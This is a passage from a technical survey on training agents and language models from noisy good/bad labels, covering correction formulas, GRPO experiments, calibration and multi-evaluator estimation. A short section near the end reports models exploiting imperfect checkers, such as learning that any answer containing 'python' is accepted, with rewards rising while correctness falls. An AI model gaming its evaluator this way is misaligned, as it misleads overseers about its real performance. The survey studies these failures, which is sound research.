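In the earlier example of a camera with a blind spot, policy A received fewer "good" labels than policy B (52% against 56%) although it succeeded more often, because p was 0.1 for A's failures and 0.4 for B's. Correcting each policy's labels with its own rates gives (0.52 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.6 for A and (0.56 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.4 for B, which ranks them correctly. Correcting both with an average p of 0.25 gives 0.49 for A and 0.56 for B, which still ranks B higher. The correction can fix a reversed ranking, but only if the learner has the right error rate for each run.

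Differences in error rates between tasks also matter, even though the agent does not choose its task. Suppose one network learns two equally common tasks, with a label signal of 0.7 on the first and 0.35 on the second. A change to the network raises the success rate by three percentage points on the first task and lowers it by four on the second. The raw labels show a gain of 2.1 points and a loss of 1.4, so training favours the change. Correcting the labels recovers the true gain of three points and loss of four, so training no longer favours it.

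#### Labels inside a likelihood

Methods that fit a reward model put the labels into a cross-entropy loss instead of averaging them, and there a shift and a rescaling are no longer harmless. There are two ways to use p and q in such a loss.

The backward correction replaces y with ŷ and leaves the loss otherwise unchanged. The loss on a run with score z becomes

−ŷ · log σ(z) − (1 − ŷ) · log(1 − σ(z)).

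On average this equals the loss with true labels. But for a "good" label 1 − ŷ is −0.286, so the second term falls without limit as z grows. A flexible network can therefore make the loss arbitrarily low by giving very large scores to all runs labelled "good", including the runs labelled wrongly.

The forward correction changes the prediction rather than the label, replacing σ(z) with p + (1 − p − q) · σ(z), the curve that levels off at 0.1 and 0.8 for the cart's evaluator. Ordinary logistic regression has to shrink high scores to account for good runs labelled "bad". With the forward correction, a score of 8 gives a predicted 80% chance of a "good" label, so the score doesn't need to shrink. A "bad" label on such a run pushes the score down with a gradient of about 0.001, compared with nearly 1 in the ordinary loss.

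The difference also affects the reward for single steps. Suppose each good step adds 2 to a run's score. Under the cart's error rates, an ordinary regression that could fit each run separately would score a run with one good step at 0.93 and a run with four at 1.39. A model that adds up rewards would need a reward of 0.93 per good step to fit the first run and 0.35 to fit the second. With the forward correction, the reward per good step is 2 for both runs.

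TraCeS would benefit in the same way, since false negatives can push the cost of even a flawless run above its limit. Applying the forward formula to the network's prediction before comparing it with the label would allow a flawless run to have zero cost. Chirra and colleagues' safety classifier would only need its cut-off for a safe step lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45.

#### Penalties, baselines and small batches

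Many algorithms subtract a penalty β · KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. Noise shrinks the average reward gap between good and bad runs but doesn't change the penalty. If the policy can produce any mix of runs, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies its starting odds of success by exp((1 − p − q) / β). With β = 0.2 and a starting success rate of 10%, training on correct labels ends at 94% success and training on the cart's raw labels ends at 79%. Either correcting the labels or keeping the raw labels and reducing β to 0.14 restores the 94%.

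Subtracting p also helps a learner that has no baseline a little, because p acts as a weak baseline. When 45% of labels are "good", a baseline of 0.1 reduces the average squared weight by about 18%. Using the average label as the baseline reduces it by 45% and doesn't require knowing p.

### Perturbed rewards in control tasks and games

Wang and colleagues gave their agents a reward at every step and flipped it at random, so the labels came from a program and covered steps rather than whole runs. A shift that adds a constant at every step rewards the agent for making its runs longer or shorter, whereas a constant added once per run does not change which policy is best.

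One task was CartPole, where the pole starts upright and the agent earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. The table gives the average score with raw rewards and with rewards corrected using the known error rates.

| Rewards flipped | Q-learning | SARSA | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 → 166 | 165 → 174 | 188 → 181 |
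| 30% | 135 → 149 | 144 → 152 | 169 → 199 |
| 70% | 57 → 178 | 13 → 151 | 12 → 195 |

With 10% or 30% of rewards flipped, a step still earns 0.8 or 0.4 on average, so keeping the pole up remains the best policy. The correction made no consistent difference at 10% and helped moderately at 30%. With 70% flipped, a step earns −0.4 on average, so an agent using the uncorrected rewards does best by dropping the pole at once. The huge gains in the last row come from reversing that sign, so they don't indicate how much the correction helps when the evaluator is usually right.

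Wang and colleagues also tested a pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright. They divided its continuous reward into 17 levels. With so many levels, random confusion between them can distort the reward in ways that no shift and rescaling would undo, so the matrix correction has more distortion to remove. A perfect score is 0. At a noise weight of 0.3, the correction raised the average score from −4.52 to −1.15 for one of the two algorithms, NAF, but only from −1.23 to −1.03 for the other, DDPG.

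The experiments used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, to train agents on five Atari games. Correction with known rates raised the average score by 70% when the error rate was 10%, by 120% at 30% and by 757% at 70%. Correction did not help in every case. At 10%, the score on Alien fell from 1,835 to 1,737, while the score on Carnival tripled.

The shift plausibly explains part of these gains. In most of these games, the agent earns 1 when it scores and 0 otherwise. If 10% of rewards flip in either direction, the agent still earns 0.1 on average for a step without a score, and scoring adds only 0.8. Surviving eight more steps is then worth as much as scoring once. Correction removes this reward for survival. A single verdict at the end of a run never creates it, so correction would probably help less with verdicts on whole runs than it did in the Atari games.

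### Noise that changes only the speed

Recent tests of the correction mostly use language models, with a program or another model as the evaluator. They are relevant because the evaluator usually gives one binary label to a complete answer, much as a person would to a complete run. The standard training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by its label minus the group's average label, divided by the standard deviation of the group's labels. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

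Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows such training or also changes where it ends up. For a single question, let J be the share of answers that are truly correct, Δ the label signal 1 − p − q, and v = p + ΔJ the share labelled "good". Under GRPO with very small steps and very large groups, they find that

dJ/dt = η · Δ / √(v(1 − v)) · J²(1 − J)²,

where η is the step size. Everything on the right is positive except possibly Δ, so the sign of Δ decides the outcome. If it is positive, J rises to 1 however noisy the labels are. If it is zero, J stays where it is, apart from random drift. If it is negative, J falls to 0. An agent that never succeeds has J = 0 and learns nothing in any of these cases.

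Rad and colleagues estimate that a signal of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their formulas imply a larger delay late in training. Reaching a 1% failure rate takes about 20/η with correct labels and about 57/η with the cart's error rates. Reaching 0.1% takes 63/η and 571/η, a factor of nine. The delay grows because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the labels. When the labels are correct, the standard deviation shrinks as the answers improve, which makes the updates larger. With q = 0.2, the labels keep varying even when every answer is correct.

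In experiments with a language model that wrote Python programs, Rad and colleagues randomly flipped the test results. Accuracy rose when the signal was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports that with a signal of 0.3, 16.0% of programs were correct when most mistakes were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct labels. So evaluators with the same signal are not quite equivalent in practice.

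### Tests of the correction with automated judges

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the backward correction to language models that solve school mathematics problems. They first flipped correct labels at random, with known rates, and trained with Dr. GRPO. The results are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | p, q | Correct labels | Raw noisy labels | Corrected labels |
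|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, although El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise only multiplies the average Dr. GRPO update by the label signal. The most likely explanation is the fixed-strength KL penalty in their objective. They also prove that, for GRPO with such a penalty, noise lowers the success rate at which training settles. If the penalty fully explains the improvement, raw labels with a weaker penalty and larger steps would do just as well.

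In the table, Llama-3.2-1B did five points better with corrected noisy labels than with correct ones, which removing bias cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the noise and its correction act as regularisation. Other possible explanations are that the training settings were poorly suited to correct labels, or that results vary a good deal between training runs.

Their tests of ordinary GRPO give some idea of that variation. The division by the standard deviation cancels the correction completely, as they point out, so an agent trained on corrected labels should match one trained on raw labels, apart from luck. With artificial noise, the model solved 75.4% of problems when trained on corrected labels and 75.7% when trained on raw ones. With labels from two real reward models, however, the correction changed the result from 76.5% to 72.8% for one and from 72.4% to 73.1% for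 the other. A difference of nearly four points between two equivalent methods suggests that gains of two or three points in these experiments may be luck.

For the correction to have an effect in GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation of the noisy labels with an estimate of what it would be without noise. This changes the scale by a different factor for each question, so questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong gain weight relative to the others. With the two reward models, this version solved 79.1% and 75.2%.

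They also measured the error rates of real reward models and used those rates to correct the labels in Dr. GRPO. In mathematics, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. In programming, the reward model had p = 0.53 and q = 0.23, so the correction multiplied every label by more than four. Yet accuracy rose by only 1.5 points for one language model and 0.1 for the other.

#### A correction that needs only one rate

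*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, last revised October 2026) compares the backward correction with a forward correction for policy gradients that needs only q. One weight that needs only q is y − (1 − q). For the cart's evaluator, it gives +0.2 to a run labelled "good" and −0.8 to one labelled "bad". The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on truly good runs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 on truly bad runs. The average update therefore pushes the policy away from bad runs, with no contribution from good ones, and points in the same direction as an update from true labels.

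This weight, too, is only a shifted copy of the raw label. Unlike the backward correction, it does not divide by the label signal, so it cannot become extremely large when the signal is small. That fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward version was steadier under heavy noise.

Both corrections come after GRPO normalises the labels, because normalisation would otherwise cancel them. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for raw labels, when false negatives depended on the format of the answer. The invariance argument does not apply to such noise, because the error rates differ between kinds of answer. With real automated checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

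#### Computer-use agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* is closer to control, because its agent carries out a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. The vision model that judges each run good or bad sees only the final screenshot. The researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates, separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. They then trained agents with PPO on raw or corrected labels, using either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each. The figures are success rates on separate benchmarks:

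| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw labels | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected labels | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw labels | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected labels | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected labels did better in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.0 points for the single agent that covers all three systems and by 1.4 to 8.5 points for the separate agents. Different error rates would not produce this pattern, because correction should then help the single agent most, as it learns from a mixture of rates. Each separate agent learns from one pair of rates, so correction only shifts and rescales its rewards.

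A larger effective step size does not explain the pattern well either. On Linux, the reported proportions give p = 0.25 and q = 0.52, a signal of only 0.23, so the correction multiplied rewards by more than four. Yet the separate agent's gain was the smallest of the three.

Another possible explanation is the discount. The study multiplies the final reward by γ^T, where γ is below 1 and T is the number of steps. If runs differ in length, raw labels give the agent more reward for ending early, even when it fails. With p = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, for example, the average reward is 0.23 for a failure after 10 steps and 0.15 for a failure after 50 steps. Corrected labels give both an average of zero. The result could also be due to chance, since the table gives a single success rate for each setup. The paper acknowledges that shifting and rescaling the rewards does not affect policy gradients on average,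 but adds that the scale of the rewards can still affect stability in practice.

### Why realistic errors defeat it

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true error rates and still found no consistent benefit. They trained a language model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answer keys taken from the same model's earlier mistakes. Earlier researchers had used such keys and concluded that noise did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, and removed those that were right.

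Zhu and Kang compared plain GRPO with five variants, including the forward correction. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than plain GRPO trained on correct keys. The result was similar with human errors. Zhu and Kang had to correct 62% of a sample of 600 database queries that people had written as reference answers. Models trained with the forward correction on the original queries were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected queries.

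In the other experiments, a random flip can hit any answer, but here a wrong key makes the checker reject every correct answer to its question and always accept one particular wrong answer. For that question, q is 1 and p is f, the share of wrong answers that match the key. The label signal is therefore 1 − f − 1 = −f, which is negative, so training on that question makes the model worse at it.

Suppose that f is 0.3. Half of the questions then have a signal of 1 and the other half a signal of −0.3. The average is 0.35, so a correction based on average rates treats all the labels as noisy but informative. It scales the labels on both halves by the same factor, so the model still learns the wrong answers on the half with the negative signal. A separate correction for each question would work in principle, but it requires knowing which questions have negative signals, and anyone who knew that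 would already know which answer keys to fix.

Training also makes these errors more frequent. The model already tends to give the answers in the wrong keys, so it quickly earns rewards for them and gives them more often, which raises f. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When all the keys were wrong, the model earned 149% more reward than it did with correct keys, and its answers became less varied.

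Random errors on whole questions seem less harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed all the labels on 40% of the questions. A language model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Reversed labels reward every wrong answer to a question, so they do not steer the model towards one particular wrong answer the way a wrong answer key taken from its own mistakes does.

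Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often the evaluator errs than on whether the agent can find and repeat the behaviour that triggers the error. In one controlled experiment they review, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. They found no test of the forward or backward correction against an error that the agent can exploit this way. For the cart, the equivalent would be an evaluator who judges a trajectory good whenever it contains a particular trick.

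*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why average error rates predict so little. It analyses a simplified policy that chooses among a finite set of outputs, and shows that an error on an output the policy rarely produces has almost no effect. Some errors speed up learning. If the policy is much more likely to produce a mediocre output than an excellent one, rewarding the mediocre output correctly can keep the policy producing it for a very long time, and wrongly giving it a low reward helps the policy move away from it. Something similar could happen with the cart if the person cares about how steadily the pole balances. Labelling a run bad when it only just met the standard would be a false negative, but it might push the agent towards a steadier balance.

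An agent that exploits its evaluator may leave no sign of it in the labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with a fixed, imperfect checker and shows that the checker's rewards can rise while correctness falls. Even the complete record of training can be consistent with different levels of correctness. The paper proposes auditing some answers for true correctness and using the results to correct the direction of the update. In experiments with a language model, this reversed the fall in correctness.

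## Estimating the error rates when nobody knows them

Corrections need the values of p and q, which cannot be worked out from one person's labels. Suppose the person calls 45% of the cart's runs good. The agent might succeed in half its runs while the person has p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. But the agent might instead succeed in 45% of its runs while the person never errs, or succeed in 30% while the person has p = 0.3 and q = 0.2. The share of "good" labels depends on three unknowns (J, p and q), so collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the share but doesn't determine the unknowns.

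Training alone does not resolve this, because each new policy adds both an equation, for its share of "good" labels, and an unknown, its success rate. But the labels do limit the possible error rates. If p and q stay fixed and the signal is positive, the share of "good" labels always lies between p and 1 − q. For example, if a person calls 12% of the first runs good and 71% of the latest ones, then, sampling error aside, p is at most 0.12 and q at most 0.29. More precise estimates require correct labels for some runs, labels from other people, or a second source of information about what counts as good.

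### Calibration sets

The most direct method is to find out which runs in a sample are truly good or bad and count the evaluator's mistakes on them. For the cart, someone could measure the pole's angle frame by frame on video. If the evaluator calls 5 of 50 truly bad runs good, the estimate of p is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.04. If the evaluator calls 10 of 50 truly good runs bad, the estimate of q is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.06.

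The estimated signal is then 0.7, give or take 0.07. A set of this size is adequate for a good evaluator but not for a poor one:

| p, q | Signal | Standard error | What the correction multiplies labels by (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.1 to 8.8 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | even the sign is uncertain |

In the last row, about one calibration set in six would give the signal the wrong sign.

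An error in p shifts the estimated success rate by (1 − J)/(1 − p − q) times its size, and an error in q shifts it by J/(1 − p − q) times its size. When the agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, an error in p therefore has nine times the effect of an equal error in q. This is a reason to spend more of the early checking on bad runs, which are also easier to find. At a 10% success rate, finding 50 good runs would take about 500 careful judgements. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) gives another reason to estimate p carefully. A program flipped rewards for single steps, and performance fell sharply as false positives became more common, while false negatives did much less harm.

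The choice of runs to check also matters. Checking only runs labelled "good" shows how often a "good" label is right, which depends on the agent's success rate as well as on p. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model method in which a second, small model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The method estimates q from the results during training. If an agent succeeds half the time, the cart's evaluator would reject 55 of 100 runs, 10 of them wrongly. If a perfect recheck of a sample found the same proportion of wrong rejections, and the learner took all 45 acceptances as correct, it would estimate that 45 + 10 = 55 runs had succeeded and that q was 10/55 = 0.18. The true value is 10/50 = 0.2, because five of the acceptances are false positives.

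Reliable true labels can take a lot of work. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a vision-language model that judges whether a real robot has succeeded, failed or not yet finished. Two people independently labelled 90 checkpoints from three robots, using the complete trajectories, and settled disagreements by replaying the run and discussing it. The model's accuracy was 0.93, but accuracy alone does not determine p and q, and with 30 checkpoints of each kind, neither estimate would be precise. Even if the model had made no mistakes on the 30 failures, a false-positive rate of nearly 10% would still be plausible.

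*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* used a much larger calibration set, with 840 tasks per operating system. If each task supplied one run, the signal of 0.23 on Linux has a standard error of about 0.03, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6. For small sets or weak signals, the paper suggests limiting the size of the corrected rewards, pulling the estimates towards prior values, or withholding a verdict when the evaluator's confidence is low.

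A larger calibration set does not help if the error rates change, which the paper warns may happen as the agent improves and reaches new situations. A set from the first week of training, when most failures are falls, can give an estimate of p close to zero that is too low once near misses become the usual kind of failure. Checking a few recent runs at regular intervals would detect this change, unlike one large check at the start.

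### Several evaluators and no answer key

If nobody can establish which runs were good, labels from other evaluators can partly substitute for the truth. Three people who judge the same runs produce eight possible patterns of labels, from three "good" to three "bad". The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the agent's success rate, three false-positive rates and three false-negative rates. Two people are not enough, because they provide only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

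The count works only if the evaluators err independently once the true label is fixed. Any correlation between their labels then comes from the truth. Writing Δ₁ for the first evaluator's label signal, and so on,

Cov(y₁, y₂) = Δ₁ · Δ₂ · J(1 − J),

and similarly for the other pairs. Combining the three covariances isolates one evaluator:

Cov(y₁, y₂) · Cov(y₁, y₃) / Cov(y₂, y₃) = Δ₁² · J(1 − J).

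With signals of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and a success rate of one half, the covariances are 0.105, 0.0875 and 0.075, and the formula gives 0.1225, which is 0.7² × 0.25. The frequencies of the three-way patterns then determine J, except that swapping "good" and "bad" throughout fits the data just as well. Assuming that most of the evaluators are better than chance usually resolves this ambiguity.

#### The Dawid–Skene method

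The procedure people use in practice handles any number of evaluators and missing labels. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated true labels and each observer's error rates together. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and re-estimating the error rates. Let yᵢⱼ be evaluator j's label for run i, and tᵢ the current estimate of the probability that run i is truly good.

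1. Start with tᵢ equal to the share of evaluators who called run i good.
2. Estimate the success rate J as the average of tᵢ. Estimate each evaluator's errors by counting, with every run weighted by its probability: pⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − tᵢ)yᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − tᵢ) and qⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ tᵢ.
3. Update each tᵢ by Bayes' rule, tᵢ = J·Gᵢ / [J·Gᵢ + (1 − J)·Bᵢ]. Here Gᵢ is the probability of the labels on run i if the run is truly good, a product of 1 − qⱼ for each "good" label and qⱼ for each "bad" one. Bᵢ is the same for a truly bad run, with pⱼ and 1 − pⱼ.
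4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority's judgement. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, one evaluator has p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, and two others have p = q = 0.4. If the first calls a run good and the other two call it bad, then G = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the run is good with probability 89%.

#### Shared blind spots

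Three people who watch the same video can all miss the same failure. Suppose the cart succeeds in half of its runs, and 30% of its failures happen out of the camera's view and look exactly like successes. Each evaluator independently passes 80% of the runs that look successful and 10% of the visible failures. The true p is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. But Dawid–Skene can only separate runs that look good from runs that look bad, so with enough data it estimates a success rate of 65%, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. These estimates fit the observed frequencies exactly, and adding more evaluators with the same view does not change them.

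Learned evaluators can also share errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) uses several reward models trained on the same preference labels to plan actions in simulated control tasks. The models' disagreement underestimated their error by a factor of up to 2.8 because they had learned the same mistakes.

One person could also judge each run three times, on different days. Each run then gets zero, one, two or three "good" labels. The fractions of runs with each count sum to one, so three of them are independent, enough to estimate the three unknowns J, p and q. This would measure slips of attention, but a mistake the person makes every time would count as a correct judgement.

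#### Trust weights that can turn negative

Dawid–Skene needs several people to label the same runs. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let each person label different ones. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from pairwise comparisons. It models the probability that evaluator k prefers trajectory τᵢ to τⱼ as

σ(αₖ · [R(τᵢ) − R(τⱼ)]),

where R is a reward model that all evaluators share and αₖ is a trust weight. If R differs by 2 between the trajectories, an evaluator with a weight of 1 prefers the better one 88% of the time, one with a weight of 0 chooses at random, and one with a weight of −1 prefers the worse one 88% of the time. Gradient descent fits R and the weights together. An evaluator whose answers keep contradicting R ends up with a negative weight, which reverses their answers and makes them useful.

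Reversing the sign of R and of every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed R learns to do the opposite of what people want. To choose the right sign, the method starts with R at zero and all weights equal, so the first update is in effect a vote among the evaluators. Hosseini and colleagues simulated each mixture of evaluators 200 times, without an agent. The method found the right sign in every run with three reliable evaluators and one who answered backwards, but in none with one reliable evaluator and three who answered backwards. When it started from a large random R, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with the reliable majority.

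They then trained agents on simulated control tasks with four scripted evaluators, three reliable and one that gave reversed answers. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the TriTrust agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard baseline that weights all evaluators equally, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust's rate. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the alternatives at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth evaluator answered at random, which is probably the more realistic test, since few people consistently reverse their answers unless they have misread the instructions.

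Hosseini and colleagues also tried a version closer to Dawid–Skene, in which each evaluator gives the model's preferred answer with a learned probability and the opposite answer otherwise. On a walking task with two reliable evaluators, two random ones and one backwards one, this version's score levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust's held at about 950. So the form of the error model can matter even when both versions can represent all three kinds of evaluator.

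The trust weight doesn't help estimate the error rates of a single evaluator. Doubling every weight and halving R changes nothing, so the method sets the largest weight to a size of 1. A lone evaluator's weight therefore always has a size of 1, however careless they are.

#### Averaging many verdicts

If enough evaluators judge each run, a learner can average their answers instead of estimating each evaluator's error rate. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask M evaluators for each judgement, which is either a comparison or an absolute verdict on whether a whole trajectory is harmless. For the absolute verdicts, the algorithm estimates the trajectory's score by applying the inverse of σ, the function that turns a score into a probability of approval, to the share of evaluators who answered "harmless". If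 88% of them did and σ is the logistic curve, the estimated score is about 2.

Liu, Kline and Wei's theorem for their faster algorithm includes an error of about L·√(log M / M), where M is the number of evaluators per judgement and L measures how steep the inverse curve can be. To keep this term from dominating after T rounds of training, M has to grow roughly as T log T. Ignoring constants, that means about 7,000 evaluators per judgement for 1,000 rounds. Their simulations suggest that far fewer can be enough. In an artificial environment with ten states and four actions, performance improved when they raised M from 16 to 64, but hardly improved further when they raised it to 256.

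However, the method assumes that σ is known and correct. If every evaluator also makes the cart evaluator's random errors, a true score of 2 is estimated as 0.93, the same as in an uncorrected regression. Adding evaluators makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

### A second signal

An agent that also receives an ordinary reward can check the person's labels against what it learns for itself. The methods that do this come from work on labelling single actions, and all of their tests described here use scripted evaluators.

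They build on Advise, whose one error parameter is the consistency C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label is correct. In the terms used here, p = q = 1 − C. Let d be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. If several actions can be optimal, the probability that this one is optimal is

C^d / [C^d + (1 − C)^d].

After two "right" labels, an action is 94% likely to be optimal if C is 0.8, but only 60% if C is 0.55. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from its reward, and uses the result to choose actions.

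Griffith and colleagues had to supply C, the probability that a label is correct, so they tested what happens when it is wrong. In small grid versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a simulated teacher labelled half of the actions, with a true C of 0.8. An agent that assumed 0.55 learned little faster than one with no teacher. Assuming perfect labels sped up learning in these games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. They left estimating C during training to future work.

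Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extend the idea to states that never repeat exactly. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, treats whether an action is truly optimal as a hidden variable and trains a neural network to predict its probability, u. The probability of a "right" label is then

C·u + (1 − C)(1 − u),

which is the forward correction with p = q = 1 − C. The method still needs C from outside, and the experiments gave it the true value. On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Wei and colleagues averaged total reward over 100 random choices of training settings. Compared with an agent that had no teacher, Deep Policy Shaping earned 16% more with perfect labels, 4% more when 75% were correct, and 2% less when 60% were correct. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Knowing C exactly therefore did not make weak labels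 valuable.

#### Estimating consistency during training

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C for each trainer while the agent learns. For each state and action, let P be the current probability that the action is optimal, and let h⁺ and h⁻ be the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels from one trainer. The update is

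C = [P·h⁺ + (1 − P)·h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻).

If a trainer has given eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones to an action that is 95% likely to be optimal, the estimate of C is 0.77. If the action is only 5% likely to be optimal, the same labels give 0.23. The algorithm then recalculates P from the labels and the new C, as in Dawid–Skene, and repeats. It starts from C = 0.5, where labels carry no weight, so the first value of P comes entirely from what the agent has learned from its reward, which is why the method doesn't need a second trainer. The algorithm averages the final estimates over the states the agent visits, giving more weight to those with many labels and large learned values.

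In a small Pac-Man game, eight simulated trainers had consistencies ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, and each labelled a fifth of the actions. The estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. The method also worked with a single trainer. A trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned that the first trainer's labels were mostly backwards. When the assumed consistency was fixed at 0.8, trainers whose true consistency was different severely impaired learning.

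Erskine and colleagues replace the single estimate with a probability distribution over each trainer's consistency, which lets the algorithm use prior knowledge and allow for uncertainty when labels are few. When they tested this with one trainer and no active queries, the agent performed well at true consistencies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The best result came from an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 when that was correct, so estimating the consistency worked less well than knowing it.

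Their full method also chooses what to ask. After each run, it requests labels for the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. Four simulated trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, helped an agent control insulin doses for three virtual patients with diabetes. The figures are the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range:

| Patient | No labels | Labels on random actions | Labels on uncertain actions |
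|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having labels at all. The experiment did not compare estimating the trainers' reliability with assuming it, so it does not show how much the estimates contributed.

In these tests, the simulated trainers' right answers came from the same reward the agent received, so the second signal was bound to agree with a perfect trainer. A real person usually gives verdicts because the reward misses something. If the cart's reward counts only how long the pole stays upright, and the person also wants smooth movements, the algorithm will treat a justified "bad" as an error. Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low estimate can indicate a fault in the reward function as well as in the trainer.

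For whole runs, a second signal could be a crude automatic check, such as a sensor that records whether the pole is upright at the end. If the sensor's error rates are known and its mistakes are independent of the person's, the two sets of labels give three free frequencies for three unknowns (J, p and q). An uncalibrated sensor would add its two error rates to the unknowns, and three frequencies are not enough to determine five unknowns.

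#### Similar situations as a second signal

Labels on similar behaviour can also be checked against each other. Wang and colleagues can estimate their table of error rates from repeated rewards for the same state and action, taking the most common reward as true. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) points out that this can be inefficient when there are very many states and actions. For continuous control, this method is close to useless unless similar situations are grouped, and whole trajectories practically never repeat.

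Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, do the grouping with a neural network. The network learns to predict the distribution of the noisy reward for each state, action and next state, and each reward is replaced with one based on the most likely level. They tested the method on four simulated robots with 6, 10 or 16 reward levels, using a program to change between 10% and 70% of rewards to a random wrong level. The method matched or came within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best alternative. On two of the robots, Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than no correction, even though it had the true error rates. One likely reason is that it uses only the observed reward, not the situation in which the reward occurred.

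The method assumes that the true level appears more often than any single wrong one. With 16 levels, that can hold even when 70% of rewards are wrong. With good-or-bad verdicts, both p and q must be below one half. An evaluator with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 still has a signal of 0.3, but calls most bad runs good, so the most common label is wrong for every truly bad kind of run.

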